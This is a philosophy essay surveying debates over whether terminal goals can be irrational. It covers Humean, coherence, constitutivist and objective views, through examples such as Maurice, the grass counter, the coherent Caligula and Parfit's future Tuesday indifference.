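Moderate Humeans need consistency to rule out some preferences. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, argued that they are not entitled to claim that it does. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

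Maurice seems to have the same kind of cycle as the coffee drinker. He can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is one option, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is another. He then has four options, which he ranks without any cycle:

1. home, when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, when the alternative was mountaineering

Redescribing options in this way can be reasonable. Mamou cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen about a guest whose host offers a choice of two pieces of fruit and will eat the other one. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. These choices form a cycle if the options are described only as pieces of fruit, but not if the descriptions also include manners.

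But anyone can use the same defence. The coffee drinker could say that having one lump when she could have had two is different from having one when she could have had three. If she may distinguish options however she likes, no set of choices can break the transitivity axiom. Broome thought the only solution was to accept that some differences do not justify a preference. One way is to count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Another is to count them as different but require the agent to be indifferent between them when the difference does not justify a preference. Either rule allows us to call the coffee drinker irrational, and Maurice too if having turned down a mountain trip is not worth caring about.

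Both rules restrict the content of preferences, but a moderate Humean says rationality cannot do this. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean allows any pattern of choices, including the coffee drinker's.

James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking whether Maurice really cares about the difference he describes. If Maurice had failed to notice that his preferences formed a cycle, he would be irrational. If the difference matters to him, he should have a further preference between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome. He can imagine this choice, though he can never face it. In the ranking above he prefers staying at home, so he passes this test.

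Mamou objects by describing Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves to ski, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing in this story suggests that she would prefer staying at home to mountaineering in Dreier's imagined choice, yet her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's.

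Mamou holds that decision theorists start from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational on the description with three options and rational on the one with four, but the two descriptions cannot both be complete. Decision theory does not determine which is right, so Mamou thinks Broome's argument does not refute moderate Humeanism as a claim within decision theory. He concedes that someone might still refute it at the earlier stage of describing the agent's options.

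This reply shows that transitivity constrains preferences a little. If the coffee drinker admits that she cares only about sugar and taste, she can't defend her preferences by mentioning the cups she turned down. But that defence would work if she began to care about those cups. A Humean can criticise her for being inconsistent in what she already cares about, but anyone who wants to call the new concern silly needs one of Broome's rules.

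### Tests that go beyond consistency

Other philosophers ask more of terminal goals than consistent preferences. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information at the right moments, and nobody praises or condemns the desire.

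A man who grew up poor and now hoards money he will never need may have no false beliefs about his bank balance. But if he thought clearly about how safe he was each time he felt the urge to save, the urge might fade. Hume allowed people to criticise a passion that rests on a mistake. Brandt's test applies to more desires, because a desire can outlast the circumstances that produced it, even in someone who knows those circumstances have changed.

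One difficulty with Brandt's test is that information can destroy desires that seem sensible. Someone who thought vividly about digestion at every meal might stop wanting to eat with friends. A related problem, which David Velleman raised in 1988, is that the same facts can be made vivid in words, pictures or diagrams, and each may leave a person with different desires. The test also favours stubborn desires. The man's urge to hoard would count as rational if no amount of thinking could shift it.

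In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick proposed several conditions that a rational person's preferences and goals should meet. Her preferences should be consistent and, other things being equal, she should prefer them to be. She should want what she needs in order to choose and act, such as staying alive and being able to think. She should not pursue goals she knows to be impossible, and her desires should not be in unresolved conflict with her desires about what to desire. If she has no reason for preferring one thing to another, she should be willing to reverse the preference for a small gain.

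The last of these conditions would rule out some arbitrary preferences. A man who insisted on the left of two identical chairs, even when offered a reward to take the right one, would violate the condition if he could give no reason. But the condition is hard to apply to terminal goals. If "I want it for its own sake" counts as a reason, every terminal goal meets the condition, and if it doesn't count, few people could defend their deepest attachments. Nozick admitted that there was still no adequate theory of which goals are rational in themselves.

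In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposed judging goals by how they relate to one another. He called this systematic justification and modelled it on the way people test moral principles against judgements about particular cases. Suppose a woman wants to help her neighbour, her colleagues and a stranger who has collapsed in the street, each for that person's own sake. She might notice that a general desire to relieve suffering would make sense of all these wishes. If adopting that desire would make her desires as a whole more coherent and unified, she has grounds to adopt it. It may then lead her to care about people in distant countries whom she had ignored. She would have acquired a new terminal goal by reasoning, but not by finding that it is a means to an old one.

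However, becoming more generous is not the only way she could make her desires more unified. She could instead stop caring about the stranger and keep only her loyalty to people she knows. Depending on what she wanted to begin with, either change could be the one that disturbs her other desires less.

Many goals are vague. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson argued that people can reason about such goals by specifying them, which means adding details about what they involve, when, where and how. Anything that achieves the more specific goal must still count as achieving the original. Someone who wants to be a good parent and a good surgeon may find that the two goals conflict while both are vague. She might decide that being a good parent involves having breakfast with her children every day and never missing a birthday, which may fit with her work at the hospital.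 Having breakfast together is part of being a good parent, so she can deliberate about a terminal goal without treating it as an instrumental one. She can also reject a specification that clashes with the rest of her life.

David Schmidtz's "Choosing Ends" (1994) asks how people could rationally choose a terminal goal. It describes "maieutic ends", named after the Greek word for midwifery, which are goals that people achieve by coming to have other goals. For example, a student who wants a career to care about decides to become a doctor, and in time she wants her patients to recover for their own sake. Choosing medicine served her earlier wish, but she does not want her patients to recover as a means to fulfilling it. If she did, she would still lack a career she cared about.

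A Humean could answer Schmidtz as Hubin answered the case of Amelia and her overbearing mother. The Humean would say that the student had good reason to acquire the goal because of what having it would do for her, but that this doesn't make the goal rational in itself. Schmidtz's account is still useful advice for someone deciding what to live for, and it explains how a person can have reasons for adopting a terminal goal without wanting that goal only as a means.

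All these proposals treat greater harmony among a person's desires as an improvement, at least other things being equal. Feldman and Hazlett question this in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, arguing that ambivalence, which they understand as unresolved inconsistent desire, can be appropriate. A woman whose two closest friends have applied for the same job may want each of them to get it. She could make her desires more coherent by ceasing to care about one of them, but it is hard to see why that would make her more rational.

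### The grass counter and the coherent Caligula

Conversely, a person can have perfectly harmonious desires and still want something absurd. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in places such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls thought that people would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that began with an early aversion to human company. But if the man by nature enjoys nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepted that a rational plan for his life would centre on counting grass.

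Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, thinks examples like this are evidence against the view that rationality is only about efficient means. She adds the cases of someone who spends the evenings howling at the moon and of the billionaire Howard Hughes, who in his last years wanted to lie drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating money. Piper finds each of these goals obviously irrational, and objects that a view that judges only means cannot explain why.

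Defenders of the coherence view can explain some of it. Hughes had once wanted very different things, and with full information and a clear head he might have wanted them again. The defenders have much less to say about the grass counter. He already knows grass well, so more information about it is unlikely to change his mind. He always prefers a larger count to a smaller one, so his preferences contain no cycles. He wants to stay alive in order to continue, and he knows that his goal is achievable. His desires are already unified, because everything else he does serves the counting. He can make the goal more specific by deciding whether to include clover, and if he once wanted something to live for, the counting satisfies that desire.

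In a 1999 essay, Allan Gibbard imagined a more disturbing case, a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Vivid information about his victims' pain would not weaken his desire, since their pain is what he wants. A general concern for other people's suffering would not unify his desires either, because he has no kind impulses for it to bring together.

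The grass counter may even do better on these tests than an ordinary person. Someone who loves her family, work, country and garden has to make many compromises, and some of her goals will always clash, while a fanatic with one goal has nothing to reconcile. If coherence were all that mattered, people could make themselves more rational by wanting fewer things. A defender can reply, as Smith would, that an explanation of many varied desires is worth more than consistency among very few. But the defender then needs a reason to value variety in the desires of someone who doesn't value it himself, and the grass counter wants no pleasure other than counting grass.

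Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that truths about what people ought to do, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's version, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. She argues that critics find her conclusion shocking partly because they picture the real Caligula or someone like him. An actual tyrant would probably also want friends, admiration or safety, and so could have strong reasons to change. Someone who cared only about suffering would be so unlike any human being that ordinary intuitions about him may be unreliable. Street gives a similar defense of a man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays, but *Against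 a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) maintains that such a man is irrational.

Street adds that other people need not share Caligula's reasons, and that they can condemn him and would be right to stop him. This makes her conclusion less alarming in practice, but it doesn't address the objection that Caligula himself is making a mistake.

A Humean can also question how much it concedes to say that these people have reasons. *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (Schroeder 2007) argues that the complaint that Humeans allow too many reasons depends on a further assumption, which many people make, that a reason is stronger the more strongly the agent wants what it serves. Without that assumption, a Humean could grant that the grass counter has some reason to count but deny that his obsession makes it a weighty one. The Humean would then have to explain what else gives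 a reason its weight. Appealing to the agent's other desires would not help in this case, because the grass counter has none that compete with counting.

In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) interprets the dispute with such a person differently. He accepts Hume's point that facts alone do not settle what people ought to do, and follows the philosopher G. E. Moore in applying it to what is worth wanting for its own sake. Gibbard argues that thinking about what one ought to do is like making a plan. On this account, someone who says that suffering is not worth pursuing rejects Caligula's plan. They really do disagree with him, even if they find no inconsistency in his goals.

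Smith hoped to avoid this result. He argued that if people reasoned well enough about their desires, they would all converge on the same ones, whatever they wanted at first. If so, the coherent Caligula has stopped reasoning too soon. Agreement among actual people gives this some support, since they often change what they want after argument and reflection. But they also start with similar needs and grow up among people who care about them. Caligula starts with different desires, and the requirement to make them more unified doesn't explain why he would have to end up wanting what everyone else wants.

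## The view that agency itself requires certain goals

Nothing Caligula wants gives him a reason to stop, so a critic who thinks he is making a mistake has to find a standard outside his desires. That standard might come from the fact that he acts at all. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier argument led to a dead end and that a more promising one starts from what it is to be an agent.

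According to the constitutive view, anyone who is an agent is committed to certain standards or goals, because they are part of what it is to act. Similarly, a chess player who moves her pieces legally but doesn't try to checkmate her opponent is failing at chess. A critic can point this out without claiming that checkmate is valuable, because trying to achieve it is part of playing the game.

Chess differs from agency in that people can stop playing it, and its rules bind only those who have a reason to play. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, therefore says that the view depends on two claims. The first is that the nature of agency yields standards with some content, and the second is that agents can't opt out of agency the way players can opt out of chess. If both claims are true, some terminal goals could be mistaken for everyone, even if nothing is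 valuable independently of agents. Paul Katsafanas's survey *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (2018) adds another advantage of the view, that it would easily explain why such standards bind people.

### Korsgaard on willing an end

Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within their power. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, stresses that he was describing willing, not wanting. Someone who merely wants to be healthy is not at fault if she does nothing about it. Someone who wills to be healthy has resolved to make herself healthy, which includes resolving to use the means.

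Kant called an instruction such as "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise" a hypothetical imperative. Korsgaard points out that the general principle behind such instructions, that people must take the means to the ends they will, is not itself hypothetical, because it applies to everyone who has a will, whatever they want. She also thinks Kant was wrong to suppose that the motive for taking the means comes from desiring the end. A duty to stay healthy would give a person a reason to exercise even if she had no desire for health, while a desire for something she could not permissibly pursue would give her no reason to take the means to it.

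Korsgaard's 1997 essay *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* uses this idea of willing against the Humean view. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means to it.
2. A commitment binds a person only if she can fail to keep it.
3. If her end is simply whatever she wants most at the moment, she cannot fail, because her end changes whenever her strongest desire does.
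4. So her end must have some authority for her that outlasts the desire, which means that she must take herself to have a reason to pursue it.
5. The principle that she must take the means to her ends does not give any end this authority.
6. Therefore that principle binds her only if there are also principles for adopting ends.

Suppose Anna decides in the evening to run before work for her health, but in the morning she wants more than anything to stay in bed. If her strongest desire sets her end, her end is now rest, and staying in bed is an excellent means to it. She has broken her commitment only if her decision still has some authority over her in the morning.

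A Humean can say that Anna, like the footballer who fouls in a rage, is acting against a more lasting desire. Korsgaard would ask why the lasting desire should prevail. Pointing out that people call acting against a lasting desire "irrational" doesn't explain why Anna should get up.

Korsgaard also objects to the view that the means principle is a truth about reasons that people discover. Anna could know this truth and still not apply it, just as Carroll's tortoise accepted every premise without drawing the conclusion. Korsgaard concludes that the principle's authority must come from the agent's autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by one's own principles.

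If this argument works, it shows that people must regard their ends as having authority, but not which ends have it. Caligula may regard other people's suffering as well worth pursuing, or he may have decided to pursue it whatever happens and treat that decision as binding.

To rule out his goal, Korsgaard needs Kant's argument for the categorical imperative, a requirement that holds whatever a person's ends are. Kant thought that a rational will must regard itself as free and so cannot take its law from anything outside itself. But the will is a kind of cause, and causes operate by laws, so the will must have a law of its own. Without outside conditions, only the form of a law remains, which is to hold universally. A rational will must therefore act only on principles it could will as laws for all rational beings. Korsgaard thinks this requirement and the means principle both come from what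 it is for a will to be a cause.

Someone who seeks a loan with a false promise to repay it fails this test, because such promises would get nobody a loan if everyone made them. The grass counter passes easily, but Caligula presumably fails, because he could hardly will that others torture him for their pleasure.

But Caligula fails only if his law has to cover everyone. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard recognised that a person might will a law that covers only his own life. She added an argument that reasons are public, shared between people as the meanings of words are. Gibbard invented the coherent Caligula in an essay on that book, to show that a man could live consistently by his own principles without valuing anyone else's humanity. If Gibbard is right, Korsgaard can show that Caligula needs some principle for choosing his ends, but not that it must be a moral one.

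### Worthless ends and lapses

The fourth step of Korsgaard's argument is also open to doubt, because people sometimes pursue ends they see no good in. Smith mentions perverse people, who may be moved by the considerations they think count against an action. Suppose a man intends to post a cruel letter to a former colleague, though he thinks it will do no good to anyone, himself included. If he knows he needs a stamp and does not intend to get one, he is as incoherent as he would be if the letter were kind.

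Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes two conflicting thoughts. People are not required to take the means to everything they happen to desire, which tempts philosophers to conclude that the requirement applies only to ends the agent thinks worthwhile. Yet it seems to apply to the letter writer too. Wallace explains instrumental incoherence as inconsistency among the agent's beliefs, and this explanation does not depend on whether the agent thinks the end is good. Broome's wide reading of the requirement, which forbids only the combination of attitudes, does not depend on this either.

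Korsgaard could reply that the letter writer must see something worthwhile in his plan, such as the satisfaction of revenge, or he would not have committed himself to it. That is often true of spiteful people. But if intending to do something is enough to show that a person thinks it worth doing, Caligula meets the requirement in step 4.

Lapses create a different difficulty. If willing an end includes willing the means, then Anna, who stays in bed, has not really willed to be healthy, and Finlay would say that she has violated no requirement. The constitutive view as a whole seems to face the same problem, because if people stop being agents whenever they violate the standards of agency, no agent ever violates them and nobody can be criticised for doing so.

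Korsgaard replies that people can try to will something and not fully succeed. A house is supposed to provide shelter, but one with a leaking roof is still a house, just a poor one. Ferrero likewise holds that only systematic failure amounts to a loss of agency. A chess player who once moves a knight along a diagonal by mistake is still playing chess, but someone who moves every piece at random is not. On this view, Anna's morning in bed is an ordinary lapse, and she remains an agent.

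This seems a good reply, but if agents can fall short of the standard and remain agents, Caligula may be one of them. Korsgaard can still call him defective, but she can't argue that he must accept the standard because he would otherwise not be acting at all.

### Velleman on making sense of oneself

Velleman proposes a less demanding aim for action. His book *Practical Reflection* (1989) begins with someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly cannot remember why. People in this position tend to stop until they work out what they were doing. Velleman infers that people want their own behaviour to make sense to them, and that this aim operates in the background whenever they act. On his account, a reason for an action is something that would make the action intelligible to the agent, given what they know of their own desires, habits and character.

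Every agent would then share one goal, self-understanding, and other goals would be mistaken only if they interfered with it. The man in Quinn's example who turns on every radio he sees has a mistaken goal, if he has a goal at all, because he can't see any point in what he is doing. A sociable lawyer who gave up her friends one morning to count grass would be baffled by her own behaviour, but Rawls's grass counter would not be, since he has never enjoyed anything else. Caligula also understands himself perfectly well, because he loves to see people suffer and behaves accordingly.

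Velleman thinks that trying to make sense of oneself tends to favour morality, because people also have to make sense to one another, and that is easier if they live in ways others can share. He does not think it guarantees morality. The pressure to make sense to others would be weak on an emperor who can order people to put up with him.

Kieran Setiya has argued that an aim built into all action is too slight to yield standards with much content. Matthew Silverstein disagrees, though in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) he treats the objection as important in its own right. The objection seems to apply to Velleman's account if the question is which terminal goals are stupid. Nearly everyone probably wants to know what they are doing, but a suitable life story can make almost any goal intelligible.

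### Smith on helping and not interfering

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, tries to show that the nature of agency has moral consequences. He borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals without getting caught, but there is no standard for being a good pebble. Smith thinks agents, like toasters and burglars, have such a standard. An ideal agent would have the fullest capacity to know the world and to realise her desires in it. What a person has reason to want for its own sake is what an ideal version of that person would want.

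Hume could accept all this, since an ideal Caligula might be a better-informed and more efficient torturer. But Smith argues that an ideal agent who could want anything at all would be incoherent. Clifford's shipowner can illustrate the argument. Suppose he wants, for its own sake, to believe now that his ship is sound. He cannot be ideal both at realising his desires and at knowing the world, because the first would require him to believe the ship is sound whether or not it is, while the second would require his belief to depend on the ship's condition.

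Smith's solution is that all ideal agents also want not to interfere with their own capacity for knowledge, and that this desire overrides the others. An ideal shipowner would still like to believe that his ship was sound, but he would leave himself free to find out whether it was.

Smith next argues that ideal agents want to protect their future capacities as well as their present ones, because someone who arranges to deceive himself tomorrow seems no closer to the ideal than someone who deceives himself today. The same is true of someone who lays traps to stop his later self from getting what he will then want. Smith then compares the agent's later self with other people, since reasoning gives people direct control over their present beliefs and desires, but not over their own later ones or anyone else's. He concludes that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to care only about his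 own capacities. An ideal agent therefore wants to help anyone whose ability to know the world and realise their desires depends on what the agent does, and not to interfere with them.

These desires override an agent's other desires but do not replace them, so Smith's theory allows almost any pastime. The grass counter may keep counting unless someone needs his help. Miles's machine could want stamps for their own sake, as long as it did not want them above everything else. But Caligula would have to give up torture, because it destroys his victims' ability to live as they want.

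Smith thinks ordinary wrongs have the same explanation. If a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it, he leaves her with a false belief and wastes her evening. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that nobody outside the family can be trusted damages abilities she will need in life.

A Humean could reply that ideal agents have to trade off knowledge against getting what they want. Smith answers that an agent with less inner conflict would be closer to the ideal. But the shipowner could remove the conflict by resolving never to deceive himself, without coming to care about his passengers.

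The moral conclusion depends on a weak comparison between a person's later self and other people. The shipowner can't directly control what he will believe next year, but those beliefs will still be his, and they will affect how well he acts then. A chess player who doesn't practise before a tournament may be failing at chess, but one who declines to coach her opponents isn't. Someone who accepted the comparison could instead conclude that an ideal agent need not care about his later self either.

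### Enoch's shmagent

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, Caligula could ask why he should care about being a good agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines a "shmagent", who is very much like an agent but lacks the aim that agents supposedly must have. In some of her work, Korsgaard describes this aim as making oneself into a unified agent. When told that he cannot count as acting without this aim, the shmagent replies that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent".

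Olof Leffler explains the objection in *New Shmagency Worries* by imagining a game called shmess. The rules of chess do not give people a reason to play chess instead of shmess, so people need some other reason to choose chess. If agency is like chess, people need a reason to be agents that does not come from the standards of agency. Those standards would then have only as much authority as that reason gave them, and the constitutive view would not have explained that reason.

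Ferrero replies that agency is not like chess. A player who leaves the board to consider whether chess is worth her time is no longer playing, but she is still acting. Anyone who asks whether there is a reason to be an agent is also still acting, since asking for reasons is something agents do. People can suspend their agency, for instance by taking a sleeping pill, but they decide to do so as agents and have to remain agents until they have swallowed it.

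Ferrero concludes that a shmagent cannot argue from outside agency, because anyone who offers arguments and expects answers is already an agent. There may be creatures that are indifferent to reasons, but if one of them uttered the shmagent's speech, it would be no more of a challenge than a parrot that had learned the words.

Enoch anticipated that agency might be inescapable, and suggested that a shmagent could still take part in it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". People can play chess this way. Someone forced to play at gunpoint may make all the right moves while caring only about staying alive, and Ferrero would say she is only pretending to play. But pretending is something people do intentionally and for reasons, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

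Smith argues in a similar way that people are agents. Someone who wonders what can be known by reflection alone is attending to a question because she wants an answer, so she is already acting. He concludes that either nobody has any thoughts with content or people are agents subject to moral requirements. But the argument about reflection supports only the claim that people are agents, and his argument about helping other people does not give enough support to the claim about morality.

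### What inescapability can establish

Ferrero shows that agency differs from chess, and that Enoch's shmagent cannot be indifferent to reasons and also take part in the debate. But the objection can survive without the shmagent. An ordinary agent can ask why the aim of agency should have any authority over her, and it isn't enough to tell her that she can't get rid of it. Being unable to stop playing chess would not by itself give a man a reason to win. Enoch (2011) returned to the dispute in *Shmagency revisited*, when the constitutive view seemed to be gaining ground.

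Ferrero admits that his reply disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. The philosopher Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that even if people must believe something in order to think at all, this does not show that it is true. Ferrero questions whether this applies to standards for action. Even if it does, he considers it a strong result that the sceptic could not persuade anyone who reasons correctly.

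Other defenders of the view rely less on inescapability. Silverstein argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standard comes from. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This is plausible, since a woman with a broken leg has a reason to see a doctor without first needing a reason to have legs. If Paakkunainen is right, defenders of the constitutive view don't need to answer Enoch's question, but they still have to show that the nature of agency does provide reasons, and which goals those reasons count against.

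That is difficult because they need agency to be both inescapable and demanding. Ferrero defends the claim that agency is inescapable only in a very general sense, as the ability to guide one's conduct by what one takes to be reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. He leaves open whether any particular standards follow. Agency in this sense rules out very few terminal goals. A person could not successfully pursue the goal of never taking the means to anything, since pursuing it would require taking some means. But a person could still want to stop being an agent, and Ferrero thinks people may sometimes have good reason to stop.

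Caligula fits the description too. He makes plans, takes advice and can explain his actions. He lacks only the concern for others that Smith attributes to ideal agents. By Smith's richer standard, he is rather like a shmagent, but he can argue back, so Ferrero could not dismiss him as a parrot.

Smith can reply that Caligula is an agent but a bad one, just as a toaster that burns everything is still a toaster. However, a burglar who keeps getting caught is bad at being a burglar, and that gives him no reason to become better at it. Agency differs from burglary in that people cannot give it up, but Ferrero has shown this only for agency in the general sense, and Caligula may be a very good agent in that sense.

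## The view that some goals are worth having and others are not

The coherent Caligula wants other people to suffer, but he can have coherent desires and pursue them well. A critic who still thinks he is making a mistake may therefore have to say that other people's suffering is not worth wanting. According to the objective view, some things are worth wanting and others are not, whatever anyone wants. If this is true, Caligula's mistake is in what he aims at.

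Defenders of this view often begin with the reasons people ordinarily give. People help a stranger up from the pavement because the stranger needs help, and they recommend a novel because it is witty. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's reason is usually whatever makes the thing worth desiring, and seldom the desire itself. If so, a goal could have nothing in its favour, because nothing about it makes it worth desiring.

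This doesn't refute the Humean view. Parfit accepted that a reason can depend on a desire without itself being a desire. A book may be worth reading because it explains what caused the First World War, but that gives no reason to read it to someone who doesn't want to know. A Humean can say that all reasons are like this. Opponents therefore need cases in which wanting something seems to make no difference to whether there is a reason to pursue it, or in which not wanting it seems to be a mistake.

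### Mud and radios

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thought that anyone who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. The mud might be a symbol of something, he might find it delightful, or he might want something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, his listener no longer understands what he means by saying he wants it.

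Anscombe's demand is easy to meet, however, because the answer only has to show how the thing seems good to the person who wants it. She found an answer even for Milton's Satan, who takes evil as his good. He could say that refusing to submit keeps his will free. Caligula could likewise say that torture makes him feel powerful. A Humean can therefore accept Anscombe's point as a claim about what it is to want something, and still deny that some things people want are worthless.

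Quinn used the example of a man who turns on radios to argue that desires alone justify nothing. The man doesn't turn them on to hear music or news, or to escape the silence. Many philosophers describe a desire as a state that disposes a person to act, and the man is in such a state. Since this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, Quinn concluded that a desire can justify an action only if the person also sees something good in what they want.

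Hubin was more willing to say the man had a reason to turn radios on if he also enjoyed doing it, because the man would then have more than a disposition. But a defender of the objective view can say that the reason comes from the enjoyment, which is worth having. To decide between these explanations, we would have to imagine a man who gets no pleasure or relief from turning radios on but still cares deeply about doing it. Such a man is so hard to imagine that we can't put much trust in a verdict about him.

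Parfit was slower to condemn odd desires. He thought that wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, was an excellent whim, because someone might simply like the idea. He loved cold showers and others hated them, but he thought neither attitude could be irrational, because nobody needs a reason to like or dislike a sensation. Some people at the edge of a precipice feel a desire to jump. Those who want to soar through the air want something worth wanting, but the desire may be irrational in people who have no wish to fly or to die. Parfit suspected that few actual desires were irrational in this way, and his clearest examples are imaginary.

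### Future Tuesdays

The best-known example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. He doesn't see the pain as a penance or as a way to toughen himself. When Tuesday comes, he minds his pain as much as anyone would.

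Parfit held that the man's only ground for his choice is that the agony will be on a Tuesday, and that this is no reason to prefer it. He concluded that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." He made the same criticism of a man who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but ignores those a quarter of a mile further away. All three men draw an arbitrary line, treating equal suffering differently because of where or when it happens.

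The Tuesday man passes the tests for consistent preferences, since he can rank every prospect without a cycle. Defenders of the coherence view might say that his indifference would disappear if he thought clearly about all the facts. Parfit replied that if "thinking clearly" partly means not having such attitudes, these defenders have already judged the attitude irrational. If they are instead making a prediction, nobody knows whether it is true. Even if it is, they have not explained what would be wrong with someone who thought clearly and stayed indifferent.

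Sharon Street, who accepted that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, defended the Tuesday man against the charge of irrationality in 2009. She argued that the charge looks much weaker once he is described in detail, and she considered two ways to describe him.

On the description closer to Parfit's wording, the man's concerns change at midnight. On Sunday he books the agonising operation for Tuesday. He can predict that on Tuesday morning he will desperately want to cancel it, so he must also make sure on Sunday that he won't be able to, perhaps by paying the surgeon to ignore him. By Wednesday he is content with the arrangement again. It is almost as if someone else took over his body for one day a week. Readers who recoil from his plan may be reacting to how he treats the person who wakes up on Tuesday. That could be a moral objection, and it would not show that he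 reasons badly on Sunday.

On the other description, his indifference lasts all through Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy. Some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a seven-day cycle in which he feels pain on Tuesdays but is detached from it, much as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals. He is just as calm about Tuesday's pain before and after it happens. It makes sense for him to have his operation on a Tuesday, when the pain won't trouble him. He is very unlike a human being, and people who imagine him clearly may no longer feel that he is making any mistake.

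Richard Chappell argues in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Indy is the wrong example of future Tuesday indifference. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference is about suffering, and Tuesday matters to him only because he doesn't suffer that day. The man in Chappell's own example has the same psychology every day and cares about Tuesdays as such. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as on any other day.

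Chappell tests whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays by offering him a choice. A machine will either make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after tricking him into thinking it is Wednesday, or make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems so reasonable.

This answers Street's claim that the case only looks irrational because Parfit described it too briefly. It doesn't prove that the man who chooses Tuesday is irrational, since Chappell relies on intuition for that. Street could say that if the man doesn't care, no fact about pain or Tuesdays requires him to care. But she would then be defending someone who knowingly arranges agony for himself only to avoid a milder pain on another day.

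### Future agony

Parfit's later book *On What Matters* (2011) makes a similar argument without the strange calendar. In outline:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, whatever they now want.
2. If reasons came only from people's present desires, or from those they would have now after deliberating well, someone who didn't care about future agony might have no such reason.
3. Therefore reasons do not come only from these desires.

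Parfit called this argument decisive. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) thinks it is harder to resist than the usual complaint that, on the Humean view, bad people have no reason to be good. Many Humeans have accepted that some people have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to accept that some people have no reason to avoid agony.

The threat is to theories that count only what the agent wants at the time, which Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, calls presentist. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or The Guise of Caring*, gives the example of a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks on the edge of immense cliffs without a rope. He knows that a fall could leave him disabled and in terrible pain, but he doesn't care. Once he was in pain he would want it to stop, and even a presentist would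 agree that he then had a reason to stop it. But using a rope would serve nothing he wants today. Vividly imagining the pain might not change his mind, though it would change most people's.

Sobel agrees that the mountaineer has a reason to be careful, but thinks desires can explain it. He proposes the principle that if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. If the mountaineer falls, he will have a reason to get out of pain, so he now has a reason to use a rope. The principle applies only once people care about something, so it doesn't imply that anything is worth wanting. It requires people to take their later concerns into account. Sobel compares it to the requirement that preferences be transitive, which also restricts what people can coherently want without requiring them to want any particular thing.

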